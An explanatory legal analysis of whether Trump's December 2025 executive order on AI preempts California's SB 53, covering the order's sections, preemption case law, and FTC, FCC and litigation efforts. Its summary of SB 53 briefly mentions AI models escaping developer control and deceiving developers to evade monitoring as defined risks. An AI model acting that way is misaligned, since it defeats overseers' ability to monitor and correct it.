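# Does Trump's December 2025 executive order on AI override California's SB 53?

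## What do the order and SB 53 say, and why do people think one cancels the other?

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The order gives federal agencies instructions meant to reduce state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It did not repeal, suspend or preempt SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as planned. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, still listed California among three states with enacted laws on the most powerful AI models.

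An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal executive branch, and any legal force it has comes from the Constitution or a statute. Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It can be express, when Congress writes in a statute that states may not regulate something, or implied, when state and federal rules conflict or Congress has regulated a field so fully that it leaves no room for state law.

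### The order's instructions

The operative part of the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) runs from section 3 to section 8.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force (the Task Force) to challenge state AI laws | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws and laws to refer to the Task Force | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
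| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice that denies states with such laws some of the remaining money in BEAD, a federal grant programme for internet access | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Determine whether they may put similar conditions on their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
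| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Recommend legislation that would preempt conflicting state AI laws | None |

All of these instructions are addressed to federal officials or agencies, and none to a state legislature, a state attorney general, a court or an AI company. Four of the sections use forms of the word "preempt", but always about a further step: an argument for the Task Force to make in court, a standard for the FCC to consider, a position for the FTC to explain, or a bill to propose to Congress. Section 7 comes closest to treating state laws as already preempted. Its wording presupposes that the FTC Act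 already displaces state laws that make developers alter a model's truthful outputs, but SB 53 has no such rule.

In Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, Trump wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a single national standard, and that it would "check" the most onerous state laws until one exists. Section 9 requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law".

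The only state law that Trump singles out in the order is a Colorado act against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force AI models to produce false results. The order doesn't mention SB 53 or California, but it could still affect SB 53, which is mostly about reporting and disclosure. Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to look for laws that may compel AI developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment, and section 6 also concerns reporting and disclosure.

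An earlier draft was more direct. The administration circulated it on 19 November 2025 under the title "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", as Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, reported. A transcript of the leaked text, *Rumored Trump EO*, has a passage about a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that California had recently enacted on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". Shakeel Hashim, the journalist who reported the leak in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, identified the law as SB 53, and the statute bears him out: the phrase about significant catastrophic risk occurs word for word in its legislative findings. (There it refers to models that smaller companies might build in the future, so the drafters had picked an odd sentence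 to call the law's premise.)

The order Trump signed left the passage out. Lawyers at the firm DLA Piper, in *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), thought the deletion notable because on the same day New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, sent a similar bill back to her legislature with changes that would make it almost identical to California's. They thought this might show what kind of state AI law would be broadly acceptable. The firm King & Spalding, by contrast, inferred from the order's timing that SB 53 was among its targets, in *New State AI Laws are Effective on January 1, 2026* (2025). Both readings concern what the administration might do next, and under either one the order itself does not repeal SB 53.

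### What SB 53 requires

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In its analysis of the new bill, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "very light-touch" and centred on transparency. By then, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

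SB 53 applies to frontier developers. The enacted text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers.

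SB 53's central requirement is that a large frontier developer write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The framework has to cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The state sets no safety threshold of its own, but it holds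 the developer to its framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

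Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. These include deaths or injuries resulting from theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

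The act also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. Large frontier developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the attorney general can sue over breaches of the reporting and framework duties. Only large frontier developers face the penalty for those breaches, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

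Two provisions of SB 53 concern federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter incident-reporting standards, and a developer may then comply with that instead. Under section 5(e), the act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". That clause applies only if some federal law displaces SB 53, and in the order Trump only told his officials to look for such a law or help create one. A reader who mistakes the order itself for such a law might conclude that SB 53 was inapplicable from the start.

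### Where the belief came from

Much of the confusion comes from the word "to" in news coverage of the order. An order "to override" state laws can be one meant to bring that about or one that does it. The order's text supports only the first meaning, but a reader skimming headlines will often take the second. Axios opened *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* by saying Trump had signed an order "to override state AI laws", and PBS used the same verb in its headline, *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*. The New York Times used "to Neuter" in a headline reproduced in OODA Loop's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Neuter State A.I. Laws*, and CBS used "to block" in *Trump signs executive order to block "excessive" state AI regulations*.

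Other outlets made claims that the order's text clearly doesn't support. In CNN's *Trump signs executive order blocking states from enforcing their own regulations*, Waldenberg, Gold and Duffy wrote in their first sentence that the order "blocks states from enforcing" their own AI rules. At Lawfare, a legal publication, the summary above Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) described the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state regulations. Nothing in sections 3 to 8 matches either description, and Arroyo's own section-by-section account accurately lists the order's instructions to agencies. Semafor's *Trump signs executive order banning states from regulating AI* (2025) contradicts its headline three short paragraphs later, where it states that the order "cannot override state laws". CNBC's opening line, as quoted in beSpacific's *Trump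 Signs Executive Order For Single National AI Regulation Limiting Power*, described Trump as "issuing a single regulation framework", but section 8 asks two advisers to recommend one.

The day after the signing, Mike Masnick collected headlines in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) from the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian. He accused all five of telling readers that a president can override the states with a memo. The charge is fair to CNN but too harsh on the New York Times, whose first sentence described an order that "aims to neuter" state laws.

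Some lawyers made the same mistake. In the law firm Fenwick's client note *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, Hayes, Schenck and colleagues (2025) assured readers that state laws on children and on government use of AI "will not be invalidated", which implies that other laws will be. They relied on section 8(b), where Trump listed subjects that the future recommendation to Congress must leave alone. Reading these limits on a proposal as exemptions from the order itself makes the order look like a ban already in effect. Josh Becker, a California state senator, was similarly unsure about his own chatbot law, part of which concerns children. "Is that affected by this?" he asked in KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025).

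Many law firms have correctly said that the order does not itself override state laws. Weintraub's *Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2026), a note for California employers, says plainly that the order "does not preempt any existing state laws". Those laws remain in effect unless a court issues an injunction forbidding officials to enforce them or Congress passes a statute that preempts them. VanDruff and Gorecki (2025), in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, made the same point eight days after the signing. Four days after the signing, Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) advised companies to keep complying with state AI laws because little of the order is "self-executing", and most of it has no effect until an agency acts.

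Trump signed the order exactly three weeks before SB 53 took effect, so Californians had never seen the law in operation and could easily suppose, mistakenly, that he had blocked it. On 29 December, King & Spalding told clients that the order "casts doubt on the enforceability" of SB 53. That was a reasonable warning about future litigation, but it overstated the order's effect on the law at the time. The firm ended the same note by leaving the outcome to the courts.

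Trump's own statements also suggested that the order would override state laws. On 8 December he posted, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week," and added that no company could be expected to get "50 Approvals" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules*, 2025). Government Technology's *‘One-Rule’ AI Regulation Might Be Bad News for California* linked the promise to SB 53 by name. At the signing he spoke of "a central source of approval" and said that developers "can't go to California, New York, and various other places" (Hendrix, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, 2025). The order did not create a central source of approval, and SB 53 does not require developers to get approval from anyone. They must publish documents and file reports, and may then release their models.

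People who think the order cancels SB 53 have mistaken its stated aim for its effect. The administration had twice failed in 2025 to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress, the first time after senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and the order looked like another attempt at the same measure. Even the web address of the official text kept the draft's title about "eliminating" state-law obstruction. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, used more careful wording and called for a legislative framework that "would preempt" state laws. At the signing ceremony, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, likewise described the order as a set of "tools to push back" in the meantime.

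Some opponents also spoke as if the order had already blocked state laws. The advocacy group Issue One complained to PBS that the technology industry had managed "to pass a federal moratorium", which Congress had refused to pass. Governor Newsom's office was more exact in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, writing that the order "threatens to preempt" state laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had already sued the administration 49 times that year, told reporters the next day that it was too early to decide on a lawsuit. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said, as KQED reported.

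## Can a president or a federal agency override a state law without Congress?

A president or a federal agency can displace a state law only with power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. Trump cited no statute that gives anyone the power to set aside state AI laws, so his order cannot displace SB 53 by itself. He also enlisted the FTC and the FCC, but their power to displace the state law is doubtful at best.

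### The Supremacy Clause and presidential policy

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". State judges must follow these even where their own state's law differs, but the clause does not cover a president's policy. In section 2 of the order, Trump declared a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and in section 3 he told the Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy. A court cannot strike down a state law for being inconsistent with a presidential policy, so the Task Force has to show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law.

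Three days before the signing, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, wrote that "an executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," but added that Congress theoretically could, as LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported. David Sacks suggested the next day that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce. Article I of the Constitution gives that power to Congress.

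The leading case on the limits of presidential orders is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Several justices gave weight to Congress's rejection of a power to seize plants in 1947. Opponents of Trump's order can make a similar argument from the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against a moratorium on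 state AI laws.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is a closer precedent than *Youngstown*, which was about private property, because in *Medellín* a president tried to displace state law. Texas had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder, and the police had never told him of his treaty right to have the Mexican consulate notified of his arrest. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions and sentences of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush then signed a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused to hear Medellín's new petition because he had raised the issue too late under state procedural law.

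The Supreme Court upheld that refusal by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Bush's reasons were compelling, but reasoned that the treaties behind the international ruling could not bind American courts without an act of Congress, and that Bush could not take Congress's place with a memorandum. Bush arguably had a better case than Trump has, because he was trying to honour an international obligation that the Court agreed was binding on the country, and he was acting in foreign affairs, where presidents have the most freedom.

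Presidents have occasionally displaced state law through agreements with foreign governments. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court ruled 5–4 against a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Court held that the law interfered with agreements on Holocaust-era insurance claims that the Clinton administration had made with Germany and other countries. Trump's order carries out no foreign agreement, and in *Medellín* the Court confined this line of cases to a narrow set of agreements that settle legal claims. The Trump administration might still cite *Garamendi*, because it involved a California disclosure law and Trump justifies the order partly by a race with foreign adversaries.

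### Orders and regulations that can preempt

When Congress delegates power to the president or an agency, the orders and regulations they properly issue under that power can preempt state law. DeSantis was right about Trump's order, but his statement is too broad as a general rule.

In *Old Dominion Branch No. 496 v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court threw out libel damages awarded under Virginia law because they conflicted with labour rights that President Richard Nixon had given federal employees in a 1969 executive order. A postal workers' union had called three non-members "scabs" in its newsletter, beside a text that described a scab as a traitor, and the three had sued. The order could override state law because Congress had authorized the president to regulate the federal workforce.

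*City of New York v. FCC* (1988) applied the same principle to an agency. The FCC had set technical standards for the quality of cable television signals and forbidden cities to impose stricter ones. The Court unanimously upheld the ban. It held that the "Laws of the United States" in the Supremacy Clause include regulations that an agency properly adopts under a statute. Congress had authorized the FCC in 1984 to set such standards.

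Trump's order does not meet this test. Its opening line invokes the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", a standard formula. The text published by the White House then cites only three specific statutory provisions:

| Provision | Where the order uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 47 U.S.C. 902(b) | Section 4, Commerce's evaluation of state AI laws | The Commerce Department's work on communications policy |
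| 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f) | Section 5, broadband money | The award of BEAD grants |
| 15 U.S.C. 45 | Section 7, the FTC's policy statement | Unfair and deceptive business practices |

None of the three mentions AI or authorizes the president to set aside a state law. Trump cited no statute for section 6, on the FCC. His order also differs from Nixon's, which gave federal workers rights that state libel law then infringed. In section 9(c), Trump stated that his order creates no enforceable rights.

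### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC at least has a relevant statute, Section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 45), which bans deceptive practices. Trump had asked the FTC for a statement on state laws and "truthful outputs", but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that it had not appeared six weeks after its March deadline. On 1 July the FTC (2026) announced that its commissioners had voted 2 to 0 to seek public comment on a proposed statement.

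The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have told users, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answers they can. A company that secretly designs a model to serve some other goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving those users. Mistakes that result from the technology's limits are not in themselves deceptive. A company can also avoid liability by disclosing the other goal, although Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warned that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

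The commissioners conceded that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law. They argued instead that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Their main example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had rewritten in May. In their view, a developer that could be liable for its customers' discriminatory decisions might quietly alter its model's answers and hide the resulting loss of accuracy.

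Section 5 would probably override a state law that required a company to deceive its customers, but such a law is hard to find. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favours uniform federal AI policy but found the FTC's argument weak. Courts recognize a conflict when nobody can obey both the federal and the state rule. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), for example, state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels, but federal rules prevented them from doing so on their own. ICLE knew of no state AI law that similarly makes it impossible for a developer to comply with both that law and Section 5.

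Courts can also find a conflict when a state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. ICLE thought this even harder to show, because Congress has long let the FTC Act operate alongside state consumer protection laws. For the same reason, ICLE rejected the idea that the FTC Act occupies the whole field.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is an advocacy group that has opposed each of the administration's attempts to preempt state AI laws. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), EPIC argued that the FTC cannot preempt state law with a policy statement and that the government has to go through Congress. It also argued that obeying state law cannot be deceptive, because reasonable consumers expect companies to obey it. This second argument is less convincing, since a user may expect a company to obey the law without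 knowing how a particular law has changed a model's answers.

EPIC's argument about authority is strong against a policy statement but would be weaker against a formal rule, because Congress has given the FTC power to make rules that define specific deceptive practices. A valid rule of that kind might displace a conflicting state law. EPIC also does not object to every national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, told a conference on 1 December that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct clashes to ordinary conflict preemption.

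The FTC's theory would be hard to apply to SB 53 even if a court accepted it, because SB 53 is a disclosure law and does not dictate a model's answers. SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, much like Section 5's ban on deception. The commissioners quoted a White House claim that California was considering making AI companies "censor outputs", but ICLE noted that they did not analyse the relevant state laws or explain how these might require deception. Arnold & Porter thought that state laws on transparency and risk management could arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users.

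The FTC's best argument against SB 53 would probably be that the law indirectly pushes developers to steer outputs away from what users want, and so is an obstacle to Section 5. The safety framework that a large frontier developer must follow may include safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests, such as questions about biological weapons. Arnold & Porter expected the agency to make a similar argument about Colorado's law.

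The argument has several weaknesses when applied to SB 53. The law lets developers choose their own safeguards and requires them to publish their approach, and a model that openly refuses a request doesn't mislead the user about any fact. If the FTC thought a framework on a company's website was too hard to find, the company could add a notice to its product and comply with both laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), in comments joined by 20 other attorneys general, including California's, pointed out that many AI companies already try to stop their models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general argued that such safeguards do not make a model less accurate.

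The FTC also chose a policy statement, which is legally weaker than a regulation. Agencies issue regulations under power delegated by Congress, usually after public comment, and a valid regulation has the force of law. In a policy statement, an agency explains how it intends to use powers it already has. A company does not break the law merely by departing from the statement, so the FTC would still have to prove that the company had violated Section 5. A court would then make its own decision about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view, set out in the preamble to a regulation, that federal drug-labelling rules preempted state lawsuits.

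Some policy statements carry more weight because they summarize settled case law. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, argued that the FTC could not produce such a statement on AI because none of its consumer protection cases involving AI appeared to have led to a ruling on the merits. When the proposal came out, the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner observed in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical.

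The FTC does not appear to have finalized the statement. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still called it "proposed". A final version would have no more legal force over California than the proposed one, but it might make some companies more nervous about an FTC investigation.

### The FCC's possible reporting standard

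Section 6 is potentially more important for SB 53, because a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models would overlap with much of SB 53. Six days after the signing, FCC chairman Brendan Carr told senators that the agency would open the proceeding Trump had asked for and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). Axios reported that Carr's 90-day deadline to open it had not started by 24 April 2026, because the Commerce Department had still not published its list of onerous state laws. In late November, Broadband Breakfast listed the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws as the order, a White House legislative framework and the FTC's proposal. It did not mention an FCC standard.

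In September 2025, before the executive order, the FCC asked in an inquiry about wired networks whether state limits on AI might be "effectively prohibiting" telecommunications services. Section 253 of the Communications Act forbids state rules that have this effect and empowers the FCC to preempt them. Congress delegated that power to protect the ability to provide telecommunications services, however, and it's hard to see how SB 53's reporting duties for AI developers would stop anyone from offering telephone service.

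On 18 December 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general sent a letter objecting to the FCC's September inquiry. They argued that the FCC has no authority to regulate information services like AI and therefore none to preempt state laws about them, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The letter did not concern the proceeding under section 6, but the same argument would apply there. TechFreedom (2025) had already told the White House's science office that the FCC lacked the necessary authority. Anna Gomez, a Democratic FCC commissioner, called that authority "very dubious" at the hearing where Carr spoke.

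The Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) supports them. The FCC had tried to make states use its methods for calculating the depreciation of telephone equipment, which affects local phone rates, arguing that this would advance federal competition policy. The Court ruled that Congress had left rates for in-state phone service to the states, and that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power. The attorneys general quoted that passage against the FTC in July 2026. The ruling is a greater problem for the FCC, since the FTC can at least point to a general ban on deception that covers AI companies.

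A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest, and tried to bar states from adopting their own. The court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules, because the FCC could not preempt states in an area it had no authority to regulate. The FCC would face the same objection if it adopted a standard for AI models without a new statute.

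If the FCC adopted a standard and a court upheld it, the standard would override any conflicting parts of SB 53. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules on incident reporting, which could include an FCC standard.

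## Can federal lawsuits or funding pressure stop SB 53?

A federal lawsuit could stop California from enforcing SB 53 if a judge found the law unconstitutional or preempted. Funding pressure could persuade the state to change the law or leave it unenforced. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have happened, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

### What the Task Force can do

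The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a 9 January memorandum from the Attorney General, created the Task Force one day before Trump's deadline. Its lawyers can sue a state or support someone else's suit, but only a judge can issue an injunction. To get one early in a case, a challenger generally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. Until a court grants an injunction, California can keep enforcing SB 53.

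California's constitution (Article III, section 3.5) bars a state administrative agency from refusing to enforce a statute on the ground that federal law prohibits its enforcement, unless an appellate court has already ruled that it does. The Office of Emergency Services therefore couldn't stop collecting SB 53 reports just because federal lawyers claimed the law was preempted.

An injunction would stop California from enforcing SB 53 but wouldn't repeal it, so officials could start enforcing the law again if a higher court lifted the injunction. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges should generally grant no more relief than the parties before them need. An injunction might therefore protect only the developer that sued, and California might still be able to enforce SB 53 against that developer's competitors.

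The Justice Department is known to have taken part in two challenges to state AI laws, in Colorado and Minnesota. Elon Musk's company xAI began both. (The department created another AI task force in November, but Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.)

### Colorado

Colorado's SB24-205 required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Its six claims were based on the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

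On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case as a party, its first such move against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). It relied on the Equal Protection Clause, objecting that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination" (Justice Department, 2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General intervene in equal protection cases about race or sex, which probably helps explain why the department chose this argument. The argument would not work against SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination.

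xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, jointly asked the court the same day to pause the case because the legislature might replace the act. Weiser said he did not intend to enforce SB24-205, "or any legislation replacing or amending" it, until he had finished writing rules, according to the motion quoted by StateScoop (2026). A magistrate judge agreed to the pause three days later. Colorado replaced the act on 14 May, before any court had ruled on whether it was constitutional.

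The lawsuit could still resume. According to the National Law Review, the April order gives xAI 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. But xAI would have to show what is wrong with the replacement, and the department would have to decide whether its equal protection argument still applied.

The lawsuit halted enforcement of Colorado's law, but the state was already reconsidering it, so the law's defeat can't be credited to the federal government alone. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) shows that Governor Jared Polis had published replacement language in March, and legislators had postponed the act the year before. California's legislature could likewise weaken SB 53 under threat of a lawsuit, without any court ruling against it.

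### Minnesota

xAI obtained an injunction against Minnesota's law on AI "nudification". The law bars companies from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing intimate body parts that the original didn't show. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, arguing that it violated the First Amendment.

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in this case, which gives a court the government's views on a lawsuit it has not joined. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department invoked Trump's order and complained that Minnesota's definition of intimate parts was broader than the federal one, so the law would cover a generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool". The department filed the statement even though Minnesota had defended its law partly as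 a measure against child sexual abuse material, and Trump had promised that his proposed legislation would spare child safety laws.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification law on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and he left the First Amendment question open, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The court's one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

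The injunction is a success for opponents of state AI laws, and it shows how quickly a court can suspend one. But it is weak evidence of how SB 53 would fare in court. Minnesota's law restricts the images that people can make, and nobody outside the court knows which of xAI's arguments, if any, persuaded the judges. California is also in a different circuit, the Ninth.

No similar federal filing against SB 53 is known, even though California sued OpenAI, a leading developer, in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). In section 3 of his order, Trump suggested two grounds for such a suit: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The second is weak because no existing federal regulation clearly conflicts with SB 53. LawAI, a legal think tank, pointed out that the Task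 Force may also use any other legal argument. The most promising of these concerns compelled speech.

### Does SB 53 interfere with interstate commerce?

The dormant Commerce Clause is a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It makes some state laws invalid even when Congress hasn't legislated. Sacks argued that AI falls squarely within federal power because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over the internet.

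He was right that this is interstate commerce, which Congress could regulate, but states may also regulate businesses that operate across their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs. California imports nearly all its pork, so the costs fell mostly on farmers elsewhere, and the industry estimated that compliance would raise their production costs by about 9 per cent. The Court still upheld the dismissal of the industry's lawsuit. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state.

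After *Ross*, the easiest way to win a dormant Commerce Clause case is to show that a state discriminates against out-of-state businesses. But SB 53 applies the same thresholds to every developer, wherever it is based, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian. Even xAI, which is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in Palo Alto.

A challenger could instead argue that the law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). This argument is more viable than the 5–4 result in *Ross* suggests. Six justices wanted to keep the test for laws that do not discriminate, and four of them thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial enough burden to continue their case. But complying with SB 53 is far cheaper than rebuilding barns, because a developer can publish the same safety framework for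 the whole country. The administration's complaint about 50 different sets of rules would be stronger if another state required something SB 53 forbids, or forbade something it requires. New York made such a conflict less likely by copying much of SB 53.

The challengers' best recent precedent is a June 2025 Eighth Circuit decision that kept in place an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug price increases. The court ruled that way because the law regulated transactions "wholly outside of Minnesota", as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reported. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention sales or offices in California, so a developer with no business there could argue that the state has no right to govern its internal safety practices. That argument might win the company an exemption, but it would not help the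 large developers that work in California or offer their models there.

### Does SB 53 compel speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts use three main tests for required disclosures, and the choice of test often decides the case:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. LawAI notes that laws rarely survive this.
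- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. This test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980).
- Under *Zauderer* (1985), the state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

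California lost an important case on compelled disclosure in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The state had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. California called this simple transparency about a product, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned that the reports forced companies to express views on politically charged questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce it.

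A second Ninth Circuit ruling from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, may be a greater threat to SB 53 because it involved risk assessments. California had required online businesses to report whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court found this probably unconstitutional too, because it made companies give opinions on what might harm children and in effect used those companies to restrict lawful speech.

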